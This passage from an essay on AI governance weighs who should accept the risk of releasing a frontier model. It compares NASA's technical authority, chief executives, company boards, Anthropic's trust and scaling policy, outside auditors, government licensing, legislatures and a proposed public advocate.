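NASA set up such an authority and later divided it into three branches, for engineering, safety and health. The 2021 edition of its rules for space flight programmes, NPR 7120.5F, requires three decisions when a risk threatens human safety. The technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable on the technical merits. The people who will take the risk, or their official spokesperson, must consent to it. The responsible manager must then formally accept it. NASA's consent rule covers more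 cases than the military's, which applies only to serious and high risks.

The technical authority is sometimes overruled. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still come off parts of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could wait on the space station for rescue if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight is weak evidence that he was right. The system did bring the objection to the head of the agency, who had to answer it in front of his own experts.

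OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a comparable role, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. An AI company could get closer to NASA's arrangement by keeping its reviewers' budget and job security out of the control of the executives who want the release.

### The chief executive

The best argument for having the chief executive accept the risk is that nobody else can act as quickly on what they learn. A chief executive can delay a release, move engineers to a failing safeguard, or spend more on testing, all on the same day. A chief executive who accepted the risk would also find it hard to blame someone else afterwards. If an outside body accepted the risk instead, executives might treat safety as that body's problem.

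The main objection is that the company would bear only a small part of a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model now instead of after more tests. The early release carries a one in 10,000 chance of doing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $2 billion:

$20 trillion × 1/10,000 = $2 billion

The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million:

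$1 trillion × 1/10,000 = $100 million

The release is a good bet for the shareholders but a bad one for everybody else. A chief executive who cares about more than the share price may still refuse it, but the rules should not depend on the chief executive's character. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic's co-founders each hold about 240 million ordinary shares. At the offer price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their personal motive to approve a release but not the pressure to pay for the company's computers.

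### An officer or board that can refuse

An internal officer sees the evidence early and can object before the company announces a release date. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, checks major contracts against the policy, and receives reports of possible breaches. The final Risk Report goes unredacted to at least 200 employees, who can report a breach anonymously, so a weak assessment would be hard to hide from colleagues. But the officer is also an employee, and the Columbia shuttle accident is a warning about safety staff who depend on the people they are supposed to check. The policy does not explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

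A board has more power, since it can usually dismiss the chief executive. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. They think this would add little burden and make the company more accountable. It would also send decisions about larger risks to a higher authority, which Anthropic's current rules mostly don't do.

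OpenAI's history shows that a board can have the power to refuse and still be unable to use it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and within four days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. The directors had accused him of not being "consistently candid" with them, so the dispute was not about one model's safety. But a board that blocked a profitable release could face the same opposition from employees and investors.

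### Anthropic's board and trust after the listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urged investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The listing did not reduce the number of directors that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects, but it gave the founders more power over the other directors.

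| Board seats | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The trust | The trust |
| Two | Holders of common shares | All voting shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote |
| One | Investors with voting preferred shares | The same |

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blog post, describes the earlier arrangement, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, describes the later one. Investors therefore lost the only seat they had filled by themselves. According to Lichtenberg, the founders hold their 50.1% through a single special share, which lapses if the group that owns it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

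This may help the company refuse a risky release. Shareholders angry about a delay could sell their shares and drive down the price, but they could not vote out the directors. But the founders would be just as secure if they approved a release that most shareholders thought reckless.

The trust's majority is also less solid than it looks. In early October one of its four seats was vacant, which, according to loops, left its directors with three votes out of six and the chief executive able to break a tie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. According to Anthropic's filing, as reported by Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

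None of these voting rights requires the board or the trust to sign an ordinary Risk Report. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, so its directors could press for a stronger rule. But under the policy's procedure, the chief executive and the officer propose changes.

### Outside auditors

An auditor can bring an outside perspective and knowledge of how other companies handle the same problem. METR, for instance, publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement in its review of the August Risk Report. Anthropic also plans to commission an outside check about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, though this check does not cover whether its decisions were good.

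Auditors should judge the evidence but not decide whether to accept the risk. An auditor can find that a company has underestimated the chance of a catastrophe, or that its filters weren't running. But an auditor has no better claim than the company to decide whether the public should live with a one in 10,000 chance, because that isn't a question about evidence. Auditors who depend on a few large clients also have a reason to avoid saying no to them.

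There is also a shortage of qualified auditors. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist for this work. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create them by promising to use them, and that until then it is in effect assessing itself. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal rules relies on private assessors, who would have to be trained and certified from scratch. In its commentary on that proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors might therefore be quicker to set up and more independent.

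### A government licensing body

A licensing body could apply the same rule to every developer in a country, so no domestic competitor could take advantage of a company that had to wait. This would address Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. The body would also gain nothing from sales. The Federal Aviation Administration already plays this role for aircraft makers, who need its approval before an airliner carries passengers.

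Anthropic supports a version of this. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous releases (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes this power among the company's proposals. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would also require developers to test their most capable models, hire external evaluators and disclose incidents. In its scaling policy, Anthropic concludes that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do this by voluntary agreement until governments act. It also wants countries to align their standards of evidence so that they don't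 compete by weakening them.

OpenAI's proposal gives the government less power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, would have to test the most capable models before release, but it could not stop a company from releasing one. If the agency missed a deadline, the company could release the model without the test results.

Some invented figures show why that deadline matters. Say five companies each release four models a year, and testing each model occupies one government team for five weeks:

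5 × 4 × 5 = 100 weeks of work

One team could test about 10 of the 20 models in a year. Under OpenAI's proposal, the other 10 could go on sale without a finished test. Under Anthropic's proposal, a government that insisted on finished tests would delay those models, and the companies would blame the government. Under either proposal, the law would accomplish little without enough skilled staff.

The lack of agreed tests is a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no settled ways to measure loss of control or self-improving AI, and that OpenAI's proposal doesn't define "severe risk". The proposal would also override state laws. The institute warns that if Congress overrode them first, the state rules could disappear before the federal ones worked.

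Critics of licensing also worry about who benefits from it. Axios expected Amodei's essay to bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. A large company can more easily pay for lawyers and withstand delays, so the concern is fair whatever Amodei's motives are. Requiring licences only for the few most capable models would reduce the burden on small companies, but not on a new competitor that had just caught up with the leaders.

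### Legislatures and the tolerable level of risk

A licensing body needs a standard for refusing a licence, and Khlaaf and Myers West think democratic institutions should choose it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. Elected representatives and regulators then decide how much of it society will tolerate, taking account of what the public values. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over this decision without a mandate, and have used the race with China to justify looser limits.

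They are right that the tolerable level of risk is not a technical finding. Koessler and colleagues, who work much more closely with the ideas behind frontier frameworks, reach a similar conclusion and call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. They identify three choices that no test can settle: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty. A company that releases a model makes all three choices, even if it never writes them down.

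Khlaaf and Myers West go too far when they describe technologists as trying to keep these decisions to themselves, since Anthropic asks for outside judges in its policy. They also call existential risks from AI speculative. That may be correct, but it is a judgement about probability, and a legislature would have to hear from people who disagree with it.

A legislature would need more than one kind of limit. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose a person to no more than about a one in 10,000 chance of death per year, similar to the ordinary risks of living. If 10,000 people live close enough to a power station to face that risk, the limit allows one expected death a year:

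10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1

An AI model might expose a whole country. With 300 million people, the same limit would allow 30,000 expected deaths a year:

300,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 30,000

Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but few voters would find the results equally acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West explain that safety engineers therefore distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that one person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an accident that kills many. Starr observed that democracies use both measures.

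The main objection to leaving this decision to legislatures is that they are slow and would be setting limits on quantities nobody can estimate well. A legislature also can't vote on every model, but it could set the limits and let a licensing body turn them into tests, capability thresholds and required safeguards. For biological attacks and sabotage, the law should specify who bears the burden of proof, because that will often matter more than the numerical limit. Columbia's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, whereas a licensing law could require the company to prove that its model is safe.

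### A voice for the public

Someone has to represent the people a frontier model might harm in decisions about whether to accept the risk. Astronauts can refuse to fly, and soldiers have a user representative, but these people have neither protection. They are spread across the world, most of them have never heard of the model, and they can't avoid the danger by not using it. A company couldn't ask everyone for consent, because a single refusal would block every release.

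Among these companies, Anthropic comes closest to having such a representative, through its trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the trustees should have no financial stake in the company, and the trust exists to help the company balance its goals as a public benefit corporation. But the existing trustees choose new ones, as Zinner notes, so the public can't appoint or remove them. Most Risk Reports also don't need the trust's approval.

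Anthropic's legal form provides some protection. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. But those people can't enforce this duty in court, because Delaware's corporate law reserves such lawsuits for shareholders. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. A lawsuit became much more realistic when Anthropic listed, because 2% of the company was already worth billions of dollars. It is still an odd way to represent the public, since it requires $2 million in shares and would usually come after the release.

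Public consultation is open to more people. Koessler and colleagues mention that American nuclear regulators used it when setting safety goals in the early 1980s. They add that oil and gas facilities in the United States must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, whose occupants may find it hard to protect themselves. Consultation suits a decision about the general limit, which the public can debate for months. A single release is much harder to put to the public, because the important evidence may include details of how to build a weapon and the company may plan to release the model in two weeks.

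Electricity regulation offers a better model for individual releases. Many American states have a consumer advocate, a public office whose lawyers and economists represent households when a power company asks to raise its prices. An advocate for people exposed to AI risks could employ engineers with security clearances, read the unredacted reports, and question the company's estimates before a release. Unlike an auditor, the advocate would openly take one side, which would be useful because the company already has many people arguing for the benefits.

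An absolute veto would probably give the advocate too much power, since someone whose only job is to prevent harm has little reason to consider the patients a new medical model might save. A better rule would follow NASA's 2006 practice. If the advocate objected, the decision would go to the head of the licensing body, who could overrule the objection only by signing a written answer to it. Where no licensing body existed, the company's full board would have to answer the objection instead.

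An American advocate would still not represent people in Kenya or Brazil, who could face the same biological attack or cyberattack but could not vote for the government that employs the advocate. Governments could let one another's advocates see the evidence and file objections, at least for the most dangerous models. They would first have to trust one another with information that could help someone build a weapon.
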